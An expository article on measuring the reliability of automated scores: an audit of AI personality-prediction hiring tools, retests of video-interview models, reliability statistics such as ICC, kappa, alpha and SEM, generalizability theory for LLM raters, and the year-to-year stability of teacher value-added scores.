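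Humantic AI did much better than Crystal on file format, but its test was easier. It accepted PDF and Word files, which both preserve a page's layout, whereas Crystal accepted PDF and plain text. The two figures are therefore a poor guide to which product handled files better.

The comparison between résumés and LinkedIn profiles is the clearest evidence against Crystal. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.233 for Dominance to 0.526 for Influence. The auditors scored both sources on the same day, within two weeks of receiving each résumé, so neither a software update nor a change in the person plausibly explains the differences. An employer who ranked candidates by Dominance would have got a largely different order from the other source.

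The same comparison was harder to make for Humantic AI. When the auditors used the original résumés, which they had scored over the same period as the LinkedIn profiles, the correlations ranged from 0.177 to 0.712. However, 57 of those 84 résumés contained some form of LinkedIn link, so the software may have used the profile in both runs. Among the 27 with no link, some correlations were positive and others negative, but with so few people, none differs clearly from zero.

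Humantic AI's median scores also differed between résumés and LinkedIn profiles. The median for Extraversion was 4.06 out of 10 on résumés without identifying details and 6.44 on LinkedIn profiles. For Dominance, it was 6.85 on the résumés and 4.85 on the profiles. In a ranking that mixed the two sources, candidates scored from LinkedIn would have looked more extraverted and less dominant than comparable candidates scored from résumés. The auditors ran the résumés several months after the profiles, so an update to the software could have contributed to these gaps.

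Twitter scores did not agree well with résumé or LinkedIn scores. Correlations between Twitter and résumé scores ranged from −0.521 to 0.232 across 20 people. Only one of the nine correlations between Twitter and LinkedIn scores, across 18 people, was above zero, at 0.020. The samples are tiny, partly because Humantic AI returned no profile for 11 of the 32 accounts.

Yet Humantic AI's scores for Twitter accounts did not change over seven to nine months. The auditors counted this as a pass, but it's odd, because people were free to keep using their accounts. Either they had hardly tweeted, or the software returned a stored answer. If it returned a stored answer, the product would look perfectly reliable over participant-time even though the audit hadn't tested that reliability.

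Adding a LinkedIn link had the largest effect of any small change. Scores for the same résumé with and without the link correlated at 0.077 for Extraversion and at no more than 0.688 for any trait. Scores on seven of the nine traits also shifted up or down overall. For example, median Extraversion rose from 4.14 to 6.38, and median Dominance fell from 6.90 to 5.65.

A vendor could reasonably object that the link was relevant, since it led to a whole profile with more evidence about the person. That would justify some change in the scores, but not a correlation near zero. If a résumé and a profile both reveal something about the same trait, a score based on both should still resemble the score based on the résumé alone.

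### Linked email addresses and gaps in the scale

Rhea and colleagues found part of the cause by experiment. After noticing that Humantic AI often gave identical results for a person's LinkedIn profile and for a résumé that linked to it, they submitted a résumé with a LinkedIn link and an email address, followed by a PDF that was blank except for the same email address. Both received the same personality scores. The software had stored a connection between the address and the profile, and then gave those scores to any document containing the address.

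One participant had listed contact details for references, and Humantic AI connected a referee's email address to the participant's LinkedIn profile. If the referee had later applied for a job through the same software, the application could have received the participant's personality scores. The auditors also changed a LinkedIn profile's score by submitting a linked résumé that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". Humantic AI offered a way to opt out, but it appeared not to work.

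One submission can alter the result of the next, which complicates any test of the product. An auditor who submits five versions of a résumé under one email address may be scoring the first version five times. The auditors therefore stripped identifying details from the résumés in later experiments. By then they had completed some runs that they could not feasibly repeat, which is a practical reason to begin with identical reruns and investigate every oddity before going further.

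Stored connections do not account for the whole effect of the link. If Humantic AI had copied the LinkedIn scores, résumés with a link should have matched the profiles closely, but the correlations ranged from 0.156 to 0.702. The LinkedIn scores were about four months older, so edits to the profiles or changes to the software may explain the mismatch.

The auditors found a different fault in Crystal's Steadiness scores. Nobody scored between 40 and 50, while many people scored in the 20s or between 55 and 65, so a small change in the input could move someone across the gap. Two people scored about 30 with a plain text résumé and about 60 with a PDF, and two others moved the opposite way. Because the scores moved in both directions, the median stayed at 22 or 23 in every run, and a tester who compared only medians would have missed these changes.

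The median Dominance score was always 5 out of 100, so about half the students scored between 0 and 5, where a change of a point or two could move someone past many others. The correlation of 0.822 may therefore reflect small changes in score. Their importance depends on whether an employer ranks people by Dominance. Steadiness had a higher correlation, 0.918, even though some individuals' scores doubled or halved.

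### How far the results can be trusted

Ideally, each pair of runs would have differed in only one facet, but the dates often differed too. The auditors ran the PDF résumés through Crystal between November 2020 and mid-January 2021, and the plain text versions around the start of April. They dismissed the delay because Crystal had given identical scores to the same text throughout April, but that does not rule out an update in February or March. The drop to 0.822 could be partly due to the delay, although an employer comparing candidates from January and April would have had a problem either way.

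The opposite is true for the LinkedIn link, and the evidence is stronger than the auditors suggest. They write in the main text that they scored the résumés with and without links about four months apart, but the run dates in their appendix show a gap of two to three weeks, from late March to 9–11 April. Humantic AI's scores for unchanged résumés correlated at 0.962 or higher over 31 days, so the delay can explain very little of the fall in correlation to 0.077.

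Some of the failures are also less serious than others. The auditors marked a product as failing a facet if any single trait's correlation fell below 0.90 or its scores shifted significantly as a group. Humantic AI failed the 31-day rerun even though every correlation was above 0.95, apparently because of a shift in Openness. It also had more chances to fail, with nine traits to Crystal's four.

The results for subgroups are suggestive at best. Over 31 days, Humantic AI's correlations for the 33 people whose first language was not English were 0.946 for Dominance and 0.934 for Extraversion, just under the desirable level. A rough 95 percent interval around 0.934 runs from 0.87 to 0.97, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance. For Crystal, one correlation between LinkedIn scores eight to ten months apart was only 0.232 among the 53 men. Its interval, about −0.04 to 0.47, is wide but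 far below any acceptable level.

The sample was narrow as well as small. Students in technical fields at one university probably resemble one another more than job applicants in general do, which tends to lower the correlations. The auditors had a good reason for choosing such a group, since its members might compete for the same jobs, but the coefficients may not apply to a more varied pool of applicants.

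The auditors also did not test the scores that employers would see when ranking people against an ideal candidate, because they did not know how employers set the ideal or the cut-off. They did not follow anyone through to a hiring decision. Humantic AI discovered the audit after one week and offered to collaborate, but the auditors declined. They had no reason to think the company changed its software in response to the audit, though they could not rule it out.

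Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could count as a valid personality test. The comparison of sources in Crystal and the effect of a link in Humantic AI are enough to support that conclusion for the versions on sale between November 2020 and September 2021. Neither company disclosed when it updated its models, so the figures don't show whether later versions are valid. An employer considering either product would have to repeat the tests.

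### A retest of video interviews

A tester can easily hold the evidence constant with a written profile by submitting the same file again, but nobody answers an interview question in exactly the same way twice. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, measured how much scores change when people repeat a whole interview.

The researchers used three sets of mock interviews to build models that predict the Big Five traits from a person's words, voice and facial movements. They trained some models to predict how people rated their own personalities, and others to predict the ratings of observers who had watched the videos. They then applied all the models to 99 students who had answered the same six questions twice, usually about 11 days apart.

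The average correlation between the two occasions was 0.46 for models based on self-ratings and 0.50 for those based on observers' ratings, but correlations varied widely by trait. Among the models based on observers' ratings, Extraversion averaged 0.70 and Emotional Stability only 0.23. Among those based on self-ratings, Emotional Stability was the most stable trait, at 0.76. For comparison, Hickman and colleagues cite a study in which scores from an ordinary personality questionnaire had correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 over six years.

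This can't all be attributed to the software, because students may have practised, felt more or less nervous, or told a different story the second time. Interviews that people conduct and score also have low retest correlations, between 0.26 and 0.35 after a year in another study that Hickman and colleagues cite.

Part of the instability came from the researchers' choice of what their models counted. An earlier version used word categories, such as words expressing anxiety, but not individual words and two-word phrases. Its average retest correlations were about 0.61 for self-ratings and 0.58 for observers' ratings. Hickman and colleagues suggest that specific words vary more between occasions than the categories they belong to. A model that counts specific words treats two answers as different when a person might consider them equivalent, so the choice of what to count partly determined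 which inputs were similar.

They also varied a facet that the hiring audit could not, the set of interviews from which a model learns. If two models both measure agreeableness, it should not matter much which group of people the developers used to build them. One model based on self-ratings gave agreeableness scores that correlated at 0.85 between the two occasions. But its scores on one occasion correlated at only 0.06 and 0.21 with those of the other two agreeableness models on the other occasion, so it was measuring something stable that the other models were not. For observer-rated extraversion, the correlation between different models was 0.66, nearly as high as the 0.70 for a single model, which is much better evidence that the models were measuring the same thing.

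Other video interview systems have done somewhat better. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports an average retest correlation of 0.72 for scores on job competencies rather than personality. In *Beyond Traditional Interviews*, an algorithm that predicts personality and interview performance was "somewhat stable" over seven months but fell short of the desired standard.

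Crystal's scores for LinkedIn profiles correlated at 0.531 to 0.868 over eight to ten months, but they may have agreed largely because they came from the same text. Most people probably leave much of a LinkedIn profile unchanged from one year to the next, whereas the students in Hickman and colleagues' 11-day retest had to produce every sentence afresh in the second interview. Crystal's higher correlations may therefore not mean that it was more reliable than the models Hickman and colleagues tested.

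## Choosing and computing a reliability statistic

Once a tester has scored the same people twice, the choice of statistic depends on how the scores will be used. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* describes two ways an employer might use the hiring software. One department interviews every candidate whose match score is above 90 percent. Another ranks candidates by predicted Steadiness and keeps the top 25. If a fault raised every score by the same amount, the first department would interview more people, but the second would keep the same 25.

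Suppose five applicants score 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 when they submit PDFs, and each scores ten points higher with a Word file. Their order is the same, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But an employer who interviews anyone with at least 75 points would invite two of them if they sent PDFs and four if they sent Word files.

| Use of the scores | Suitable statistic | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
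| Putting people in order | Spearman's or Kendall's rank correlation | A shift that affects everyone equally |
| Comparing scores with a fixed cut-off | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, with the size of any shift | How many people are near the cut-off |
| Sorting people into categories | Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | Which category causes the trouble |
| Adding up items to make one score | Cronbach's alpha | Differences between occasions |
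| Accepting or rejecting people | Flip rate | Changes that do not cross the cut-off |
| Interpreting one person's score | Standard error of measurement | Systematic error |

### Rank order and absolute agreement

Spearman's correlation, which the hiring auditors used, replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's tau compares people in pairs. If there are no ties, it equals the share of pairs that keep their order in both runs minus the share that swap, so a tau of 0.6 means 80 percent of pairs kept their order and 20 percent swapped. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used tau to compare language models' ratings of mathematics lessons with experts' ratings, because models and people may use the same rating scale differently.

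Both statistics describe the whole list, which may be more than the employer needs. If the software reshuffles only the weakest candidates, the correlation falls but the top 25 stay the same. A tester can instead count how many candidates are in the top 25 of both lists.

Unlike a rank correlation, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can take shifts into account, depending on the form the tester chooses. Scores from two runs vary because people differ (variance σ²ₚ), because one run gives higher scores overall (σ²ₛ), and because individual scores move up or down unpredictably (σ²ₑ). Two common forms are

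ICC for consistency = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₑ)

ICC for absolute agreement = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₛ + σ²ₑ)

The five applicants' scores have a variance of 62.5 within each run, the ten-point shift adds 50, and the scores don't otherwise change between runs. The ICC for consistency is therefore 1, and the ICC for absolute agreement is 62.5/112.5, or about 0.56. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a clear gap between them reveals a shift. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, consistency is enough for a researcher who wants the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but choosing the faces above a preset score requires absolute agreement.

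The ICC has ten forms, so a report that gives only "the ICC" is hard to interpret. In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) advise using absolute agreement for every test-retest study. Some forms describe a single score and others the average of several, and the average is usually more reliable. If an employer scores each applicant once, a coefficient for the average of three runs overstates the software's reliability in use.

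A tester can also check for a shift with a test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but the result depends on the number of people. All five applicants gained ten points, yet the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 limit and is the smallest possible with five people. With many thousands of people, a shift of a tenth of a point could be statistically significant. It is more useful to report the shift in points, with a confidence interval, and compare it with the distances that matter to the employer.

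### Categories, items and decisions

When a system assigns categories, the obvious statistic is the percentage of cases on which two runs agree, but some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The program that labeled 50 people twice rated 44 of them low risk both times and changed three in each direction. Each run labeled 6 percent of people high risk, so two unrelated runs would agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7 percent of people. Actual agreement was 88 percent, giving a kappa of about −0.06. If each run had labeled half the people high risk and six people had still changed category, agreement would again be 88 percent but kappa would be 0.76.

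Cohen's kappa compares two sources at a time. A weighted version treats a disagreement between "low" and "high" as worse than one between "low" and "medium". Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, but it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with either categories or numerical scores. Both statistics give one figure for all the categories, so a tester should also look at the table showing which labels changed into which.

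Cronbach's alpha, despite the similar name, measures agreement among the items that make up one score. For K items with equal variances and an average correlation of r̄ between pairs, the formula is

alpha = K·r̄ / (1 + (K − 1)·r̄)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.1 have an alpha of 0.53, and forty such items have an alpha of 0.82. The longer test gives a more reliable total because more errors cancel out, but its items are no more strongly correlated. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure one thing. Suppose a questionnaire has six items about punctuality and six about sociability, and items correlate at 0.6 within each set and at zero between sets. The average correlation is 0.27 and alpha is 0.82, although the total combines two unrelated traits. *What Is Coefficient Alpha?* (Cortina, 1993) uses hypothetical tests to show how alpha changes with the number of items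 and the number of unrelated dimensions.

*Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) points out that alpha is a lower bound on reliability in the classical theory. This holds only if the items' errors are unrelated, because shared errors inflate alpha just as they inflate a retest correlation.

For decisions, the simplest statistic is the flip rate, the share of decisions that change when only an irrelevant feature of the input changes. The file format changed the result for two of the five applicants, so the flip rate was 40 percent. With a cut-off of 95, nobody would have passed in either format, so the rate would have been zero. A tester needs to calculate the rate at the cut-off the employer uses.

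The overall flip rate can look low when few people receive the decision that matters. In *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010) simulated 10,000 candidates taking the same examination twice, with a reliability of 0.9 and a pass mark one standard deviation above the average. Only 9.3 percent of candidates got a different pass/fail result the second time, but 458 of the 1,565 who passed the first time (29 percent) failed the second.

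The direction of the flips helps distinguish random error from a systematic shift. In the simulation, 458 candidates went from pass to fail and 471 from fail to pass, as one would expect from random error. Both applicants whose results depended on file format did better with Word, which points to a shift.

### How far one person's score may be off

None of the correlation coefficients gives an applicant or a teacher a margin of error in points. The standard error of measurement (SEM) does. Random error makes up a share of the score variance equal to 1 − reliability. Multiplying that share by the variance and taking the square root gives

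SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. The National Research Council considers the SEM more useful than the reliability coefficient for most purposes and compares it to the margin of error in an opinion poll. It considers the margin particularly important when a test score decides something serious about a student.

The following table uses a scale with a standard deviation of 15. The last two columns assume normal distributions, and the final one also assumes an average score of 100 and a cut-off of 115.

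| Reliability | SEM | True score 5 points above the cut-off: chance of scoring below it | Observed score 5 points above the cut-off: chance that the true score is below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.4 points | 7% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 4.7 points | 15% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 6.7 points | 23% | 43% |
| 0.50 | 10.6 points | 32% | 75% |

The third column covers people whose true score is 120. If the reliability is 0.90, their scores scatter around 120 with a standard deviation of 4.7, and about 15 percent of them score below 115 and fail. If the reliability is 0.95, 7 percent still fail.

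An employer has a different problem, because the employer sees only the observed score. More people have true scores a little below 120 than a little above it, since 120 is well above the average. An observed score of 120 is therefore more often a lucky result than an unlucky one. In the classical theory the best estimate of the true score is

estimated true score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

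With a reliability of 0.80, the estimated true score is 100 + 0.80 × 20, or 116. True scores scatter around the estimate with a standard deviation of SD × √(reliability × (1 − reliability)), which is 6 points here, so 43 percent of people who score 120 have a true score below 115. With a reliability of 0.50, the estimate is only 110, and most people who score 120 have a true score below 115. The figures also depend on the cut-off. If it were 100 and the reliability were 0.80, only 25 percent of people who scored 105 would have a true score below the cut-off.

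Tighe and colleagues warn against confusing this second kind of error, the standard error of estimation, with the SEM. They add that the SEM describes a randomly chosen candidate and may not suit candidates at the extremes, where a test can be more or less precise than average.

Comparing two scores requires a wider margin because both contain error. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, gives a formula for the smallest difference between two measurements of one person that is unlikely to be due to chance:

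smallest detectable difference = √2 × 1.96 × SEM

At a reliability of 0.90 this is about 13 points, or nearly a whole standard deviation.

### Why a uniform group lowers the coefficient

Because the reliability coefficient is a ratio, it can fall even when the error stays the same. Matheson gives the example of a bathroom scale, which is highly reliable for telling a feather from a brick but useless for detecting the slight differences between bricks from one factory.

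The test with a reliability of 0.90 in the table has a total variance of 225, of which 202.5 is true variance and 22.5 is error. If an employer gives it to a shortlist of people whose true scores are half as spread out, the true variance falls to a quarter, or 50.6, while the error variance stays at 22.5. The reliability drops to 50.6/73.1, or 0.69, but the SEM is still 4.7 points.

Tighe and colleagues observed the same effect in their simulation. When all 10,000 candidates took the examination twice, the two sets of marks correlated at 0.897. Those who passed the first time then took it a third time, and their marks on the second and third attempts correlated at only 0.704. The SEM was 3.07 percentage points for the whole group and 3.18 for those who had passed.

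They found this pattern in the written examinations that British doctors take before specialist training. From late 2005 to 2008, Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.912 for Part 1 and 0.828 for Part 2, but Part 2 had the smaller standard error of measurement (SEM), at 2.77 percentage points compared with 3.25 for Part 1. Because only those who pass Part 1 may enter Part 2, the Part 2 candidates were more alike, which lowered alpha even though their marks contained less error.

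The regulator had suggested a minimum coefficient of 0.80, and Part 2 had often fallen short. Partly for that reason, the organisers lengthened the examination from about 150 questions to 180 and then to about 270. The pressure to raise the coefficient made the test more accurate, reducing the SEM from roughly 3.5 percentage points to 2.8, but it also added a second day of examinations.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found that internal consistency can reveal almost nothing about a scorer's accuracy. A language model checked short science answers against lists of ten points. KR-20, a form of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the model's error rate held at 4.72 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in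 quality. Anyone who has the correct verdicts for a sample can make the same comparison by calculating KR-20 for both those and the scorer's verdicts.

Tighe and colleagues conclude that the SEM is a better measure of an examination's quality. That is right for judging one person's mark against a fixed pass mark, but the lower coefficient in a uniform group is also informative. An employer choosing among ten very similar finalists needs to know that the test can hardly distinguish them, and an SEM of 4.7 points shows this only when compared with the spread of their scores. A tester should report the coefficient, the SEM and the standard deviation together, and draw the sample from the kind of people the system will score.

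### Where 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 come from

The usual reliability thresholds come from a textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. In the 1978 edition, he recommended 0.80 for basic research. For decisions about individuals that depend on their exact scores, he set a minimum of 0.90 and called 0.95 desirable (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006, *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*).

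His reason for the lower figure was that researchers mostly study correlations and group averages. The correlation they observe depends on the reliability of both measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the true correlation between measures A and B is 0.50 and B is perfectly reliable, the observed correlation is 0.447 when A's reliability is 0.80 and 0.474 when it is 0.90. *A standard for test reliability in group research* reports that Nunnally thought raising reliability much beyond 0.80 was often a waste of time and money for such a small gain.

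Errors in one person's score do not average out in this way. Nunnally wrote that in such cases it is "frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted". He pointed out that even at a reliability of 0.90, the SEM is almost a third of the standard deviation (√0.10 ≈ 0.316). This is the SEM of 4.7 points in the table. He did not derive 0.90 or 0.95 from an acceptable number of wrong decisions, so they are judgements about how much error is tolerable.

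Many researchers cite Nunnally for a lower figure, 0.70, but he recommended it only for the early stages of research, when a rough instrument saves time. The 1967 edition had suggested 0.50 or 0.60 for those stages. Lance and colleagues searched 11 journals from 2000 to 2004 and found 90 citations of the 1978 edition, 40 of them for the 0.70 threshold. Only four of those 40 concerned the early stages of research or the development of a new scale.

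The habit has spread to AI. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) credits Nunnally with the 0.7 threshold and treats a low value as a sign that a language model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that the value also depends on how varied the judged texts are, so a capable judge could fall below the threshold if the texts are similar.

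Other thresholds also conflict. Koo and Li call an ICC from 0.75 to 0.90 good and one above 0.90 excellent. Matheson cites older standards for test-retest studies that call anything above 0.75 excellent. An ICC of 0.78 is therefore excellent, good, or unacceptable for decisions about individuals, depending on the standard. The older standards were more lenient because they were meant for questionnaires whose respondents might really have changed between the two tests.

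A fixed threshold can also become a target. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* examined three large collections of published alpha values and found more at exactly 0.70 than legitimate practices could explain. Researchers may have dropped items until a scale reached the threshold, or journals may have rejected papers whose scales fell short.

*Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* calls the advice to rely on reliability thresholds of 0.80 or 0.90 for measuring individuals misguided, and recommends using the standard error of measurement (SEM). That seems right for a fixed cut-off score. With an SEM of 4.7 points, for example, a user can work out how many people near the cut-off will get the wrong result and decide whether that is acceptable. Reliability thresholds are still useful when a buyer compares several products on the same group of people and needs to eliminate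 the worst quickly.

### Separating several sources of error

A language model's score can change when someone reruns it, rewords the prompt or switches to another model. A test that varies only one of these conditions may greatly underestimate the total error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each condition, or facet, contributes to that error and predicts how reliable the scores would be under a different design.

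*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method to researchers who use language models to rate English learners' writing. Kishore simulated the data by choosing the size of each source of variation and generating ratings to match, so the figures illustrate the calculation but are not evidence about real models.

In the example, 120 learners each write a request to a professor for more time on an assignment. Three models rate the appropriateness of each request from 0 to 5. Each model rates every request five times under each of four wordings of the same instructions, for a total of 7,200 ratings. The wordings differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the order in which they describe the levels of the scale.

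The first step, called a G-study, divides the variance of the ratings into eight components. Some describe how severe a prompt or model is overall. Others, called interactions, describe disagreements about particular requests. The response × model component, for instance, is large if one model rates the first request above the second and another model does the reverse. The table gives Kishore's estimate of each component and shows how three statistics treat it. "Signal" means that the statistic counts the component as a real difference between requests.

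| Component | Variance | Agreement between reruns | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1.089 | signal | signal | signal |
| Response × prompt | 0.052 | signal | error | error |
| Response × model | 0.154 | signal | error | error |
| Response × prompt × model | 0.072 | signal | error | error |
| Reruns and unexplained | 0.108 | error | error | error |
| Prompt | 0.053 | left out | left out | error |
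| Model | 0.077 | left out | left out | error |
| Prompt × model | 0.009 | left out | left out | error |

A tester who reruns one model with one prompt can detect only the rerun error. Any quirk of that model or prompt recurs each time and looks like a real difference between requests. The expected agreement is

(1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 1.367 / 1.475 = 0.93

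This matches the median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93 that Kishore obtained by comparing the reruns directly.

The generalizability coefficient answers a broader question: how well would the order of the requests hold up with another acceptable prompt and model? The three interactions that involve the response now count as error:

generalizability = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74

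For a cut-off, the severity of the prompt and the model matters as well. The average rating ranged from 2.41 to 2.97 across the three models, so a pass mark of 2.7 would be much harder to reach with one model than with another. The dependability coefficient adds these differences to the error:

dependability = 1.089 / (1.475 + 0.053 + 0.077 + 0.009) = 1.089 / 1.614 = 0.67

The two coefficients therefore parallel the ICC for consistency and the ICC for absolute agreement. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which uses the theory to audit language models' brand recommendations, notes that the ICC is a special case of the generalizability coefficient.

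The same variance components also give the typical error of a rating in points. A tester who only reran one configuration would estimate this error at √0.108, or about 0.33 points. Including variance from the prompt and model raises the estimate to √0.525, or about 0.72 points on a five-point scale.

### Why rerunning helps least

The second step, a D-study, predicts what averaging more ratings would achieve. If a researcher averages over Q prompts, M models and R runs of each combination, the error that affects the order of the requests is

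0.052/Q + 0.154/M + 0.072/(Q·M) + 0.108/(Q·M·R)

The number of runs divides only the last term. Using five runs with one prompt and one model reduces that term from 0.108 to 0.022 and raises generalizability from 0.74 to 0.78. Even infinitely many runs would leave an error of 0.278, so the coefficient cannot exceed 1.089/1.367, or 0.80. Adding a model reduces the largest error term and the last two, because each new model also adds a run.

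Suppose a researcher can collect four ratings per request. Four reruns of one configuration give a generalizability of 0.78, four prompts with one model give 0.84, and two prompts with two models give 0.88. Kishore concludes that spreading the ratings over prompts and models helps most. The formula also gives 0.89 for four models with a single prompt, so in this example most of the benefit comes from adding models. In real data, prompts could cause more disagreement than models, and then adding prompts would help more.

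Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, has a similar limit. It makes reruns agree more closely but does not remove the differences between prompts and between models. Coefficients can also be high even when all the models and prompts share an error, such as the preference for longer answers that Kishore built into the simulated ratings.

Whether differences between models count as error depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the scores are supposed to reflect the scores any capable model would give, the three models are a sample from a larger set, and averaging one run of each across all four prompts gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.93. If the researcher will always use these same three models, the quantity being measured is their average score. The response × model component, divided by three, then counts as signal instead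 of error, and the coefficient rises to 0.98, which is valid only for claims about these three models.

The variance estimates for prompts and models are also very uncertain, because they are based on only four prompts and three models. The 95 percent interval for the model component runs from 0.020 to 4.136. With everything else in the formula unchanged, using the upper limit lowers the dependability of a single rating from 0.67 to 0.19, while using the lower limit raises it only to 0.70. Kishore suggests testing six to ten carefully checked wordings, since prompts are easy to write. Suitable models are harder to find, and a researcher who has only three may have to limit the claim to those three.

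## Telling measurement error from real change over time

Test-retest reliability assumes that what is being measured has not changed between measurements. This holds when a model scores the same essay under a reworded prompt, but teachers may change from one year to the next. A low correlation between their scores from two years may therefore reflect real change as well as error. Teacher scores are a good place to check the assumption because districts have used them to decide pay and tenure.

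The scores come from value-added models, which rate teachers by changes in their students' test results. A typical model predicts each student's result from earlier results and from factors such as poverty or disability. The teacher's score is the average gap between the actual and predicted results. For a class of 20, that average is based on only 20 gaps, and each depends on the student's luck on the day as well as on the teaching.

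### What one extreme case can show

Jacobs and Wallach discuss Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with more than 26 years' experience, whose case they take from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*. A value-added model gave Clifford 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach consider it extremely unlikely that a teacher's effectiveness would change so much in a year, so they conclude that the swing may reflect a mismatch between the construct and its operationalization.

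At least one of the scores was probably badly wrong, though we can't tell which from the pair. It is harder to infer a mismatch between students' progress and teachers' effectiveness, because even if progress captured effectiveness perfectly, a few lucky or unlucky results could still move a teacher far up or down the list.

The case is also weak evidence of how often such swings happen, because writers tend to choose striking examples. Suppose the scores are percentile ranks from a normal distribution. If scores in consecutive years correlate at 0.3, a teacher at the 6th percentile has about a 1 percent chance of reaching the 96th or higher the next year. At a correlation of 0.5 the chance is about 0.2 percent, and at 0.7 it is roughly 1 in 30,000. A city with thousands of teachers would therefore have a few jumps like Clifford's every year if the correlation were 0.3, and almost none if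 it were 0.7. Finding the actual correlation requires the scores of all the teachers.

### Splitting the variation in five Florida districts

McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, had such data for mathematics teachers in five large Florida school districts from 2000–01 to 2004–05. Teachers' scores in consecutive years correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary school and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle school, depending on the district and the model. These figures exclude teachers with fewer than 15 students in a year, whose scores were much less precise. Even so, only about a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year stayed there the next year, and about a tenth dropped to the bottom fifth.

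To explain the movement, McCaffrey and colleagues treated each yearly score as a sum of three parts:

score = lasting effect + that year's change + sampling error

Sampling error comes from chance variation among individual students, and the model's standard errors estimate its size. When a teacher's scores varied between years by more than sampling error could explain, the researchers attributed the excess to yearly change. They treated whatever was common to all of a teacher's years as the lasting effect.

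The table shows the result for Dade, one of the five districts, using a model that measures students' gains and adjusts for their characteristics.

| Share of the variance in teachers' scores | Elementary | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between teachers | 29.7% | 42.7% |
| Yearly change | 41.1% | 22.8% |
| Sampling error | 29.2% | 34.5% |

Under this model, the expected correlation between two years equals the share in the first row, or about 0.30 for elementary teachers. Interpreting that correlation as the reliability coefficient would mean attributing 70 percent of the variance to random error, when sampling error made up only 29 percent. Across districts and models, sampling error accounted for 30 to 60 percent of the variance. Lasting differences made up about half of the remainder for elementary teachers and about 70 percent of it for middle school teachers.

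However, McCaffrey and colleagues include under "yearly change" a disruptive student, the chemistry of a class, conditions on the day of the test, and a lucky match between the questions and what the teacher had emphasised. These do differ from year to year, but a district that wants to measure the teacher should count them as error. The researchers found that teachers' experience, training and qualifications accounted for less than 1 percent of the yearly changes in elementary schools and 2 to 7 percent in middle schools.

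They nevertheless conclude that the variability remaining in multi-year scores appears to reflect true changes in performance. Their method cannot establish this, because it shows only that something affected many of a teacher's students at once. The cause could as easily be building work outside the examination room as better teaching.

The lasting effect can also contain error. If a school gives the same teacher its strongest students every year and the model does not fully adjust for this, the advantage recurs and looks like good teaching. McCaffrey and colleagues suspect this happened in the model with the highest correlations, which reached 0.67. Its estimates of the lasting differences between teachers were larger than the other models' estimates for the same teachers, and the extra differences probably came from how schools assigned students to classes.

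### Other occupations and longer averages

Defenders of value-added scores can reply that performance varies over time in most jobs. McCaffrey and colleagues collected correlations from earlier studies of other workers. Insurance sales correlated at 0.22 to 0.63 from month to month, students' ratings of university teachers at 0.38 to 0.72 from one semester to the next, and baseball players' batting averages at 0.32 to 0.48 from year to year. Salespeople and athletes commonly receive bonuses for such results, so the researchers suggest value-added scores might support performance pay for teachers.

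The comparison with batting averages is a good reason not to expect a sound measure to rank the same teachers at the top every year. It is a weaker reason to trust the scores, because luck affects batting averages too, and similar correlations may just mean that the measures contain similar amounts of noise. How stable the scores need to be also depends on the decision, since paying one year's bonus to the wrong teacher does less damage than dismissing the wrong one.

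Sewing machine operators' hourly piece-rate earnings correlated at 0.92 between consecutive weeks but at only 0.55 over 23 weeks. The shortfall from 1 to 0.92 reflects both random error and one week of real change, so random error can make up at most about 8 percent of the variance. Most of the further drop to 0.55 must reflect real changes in output or working conditions. Value-added scores normally appear only once a year, so they can't be compared over such short intervals.

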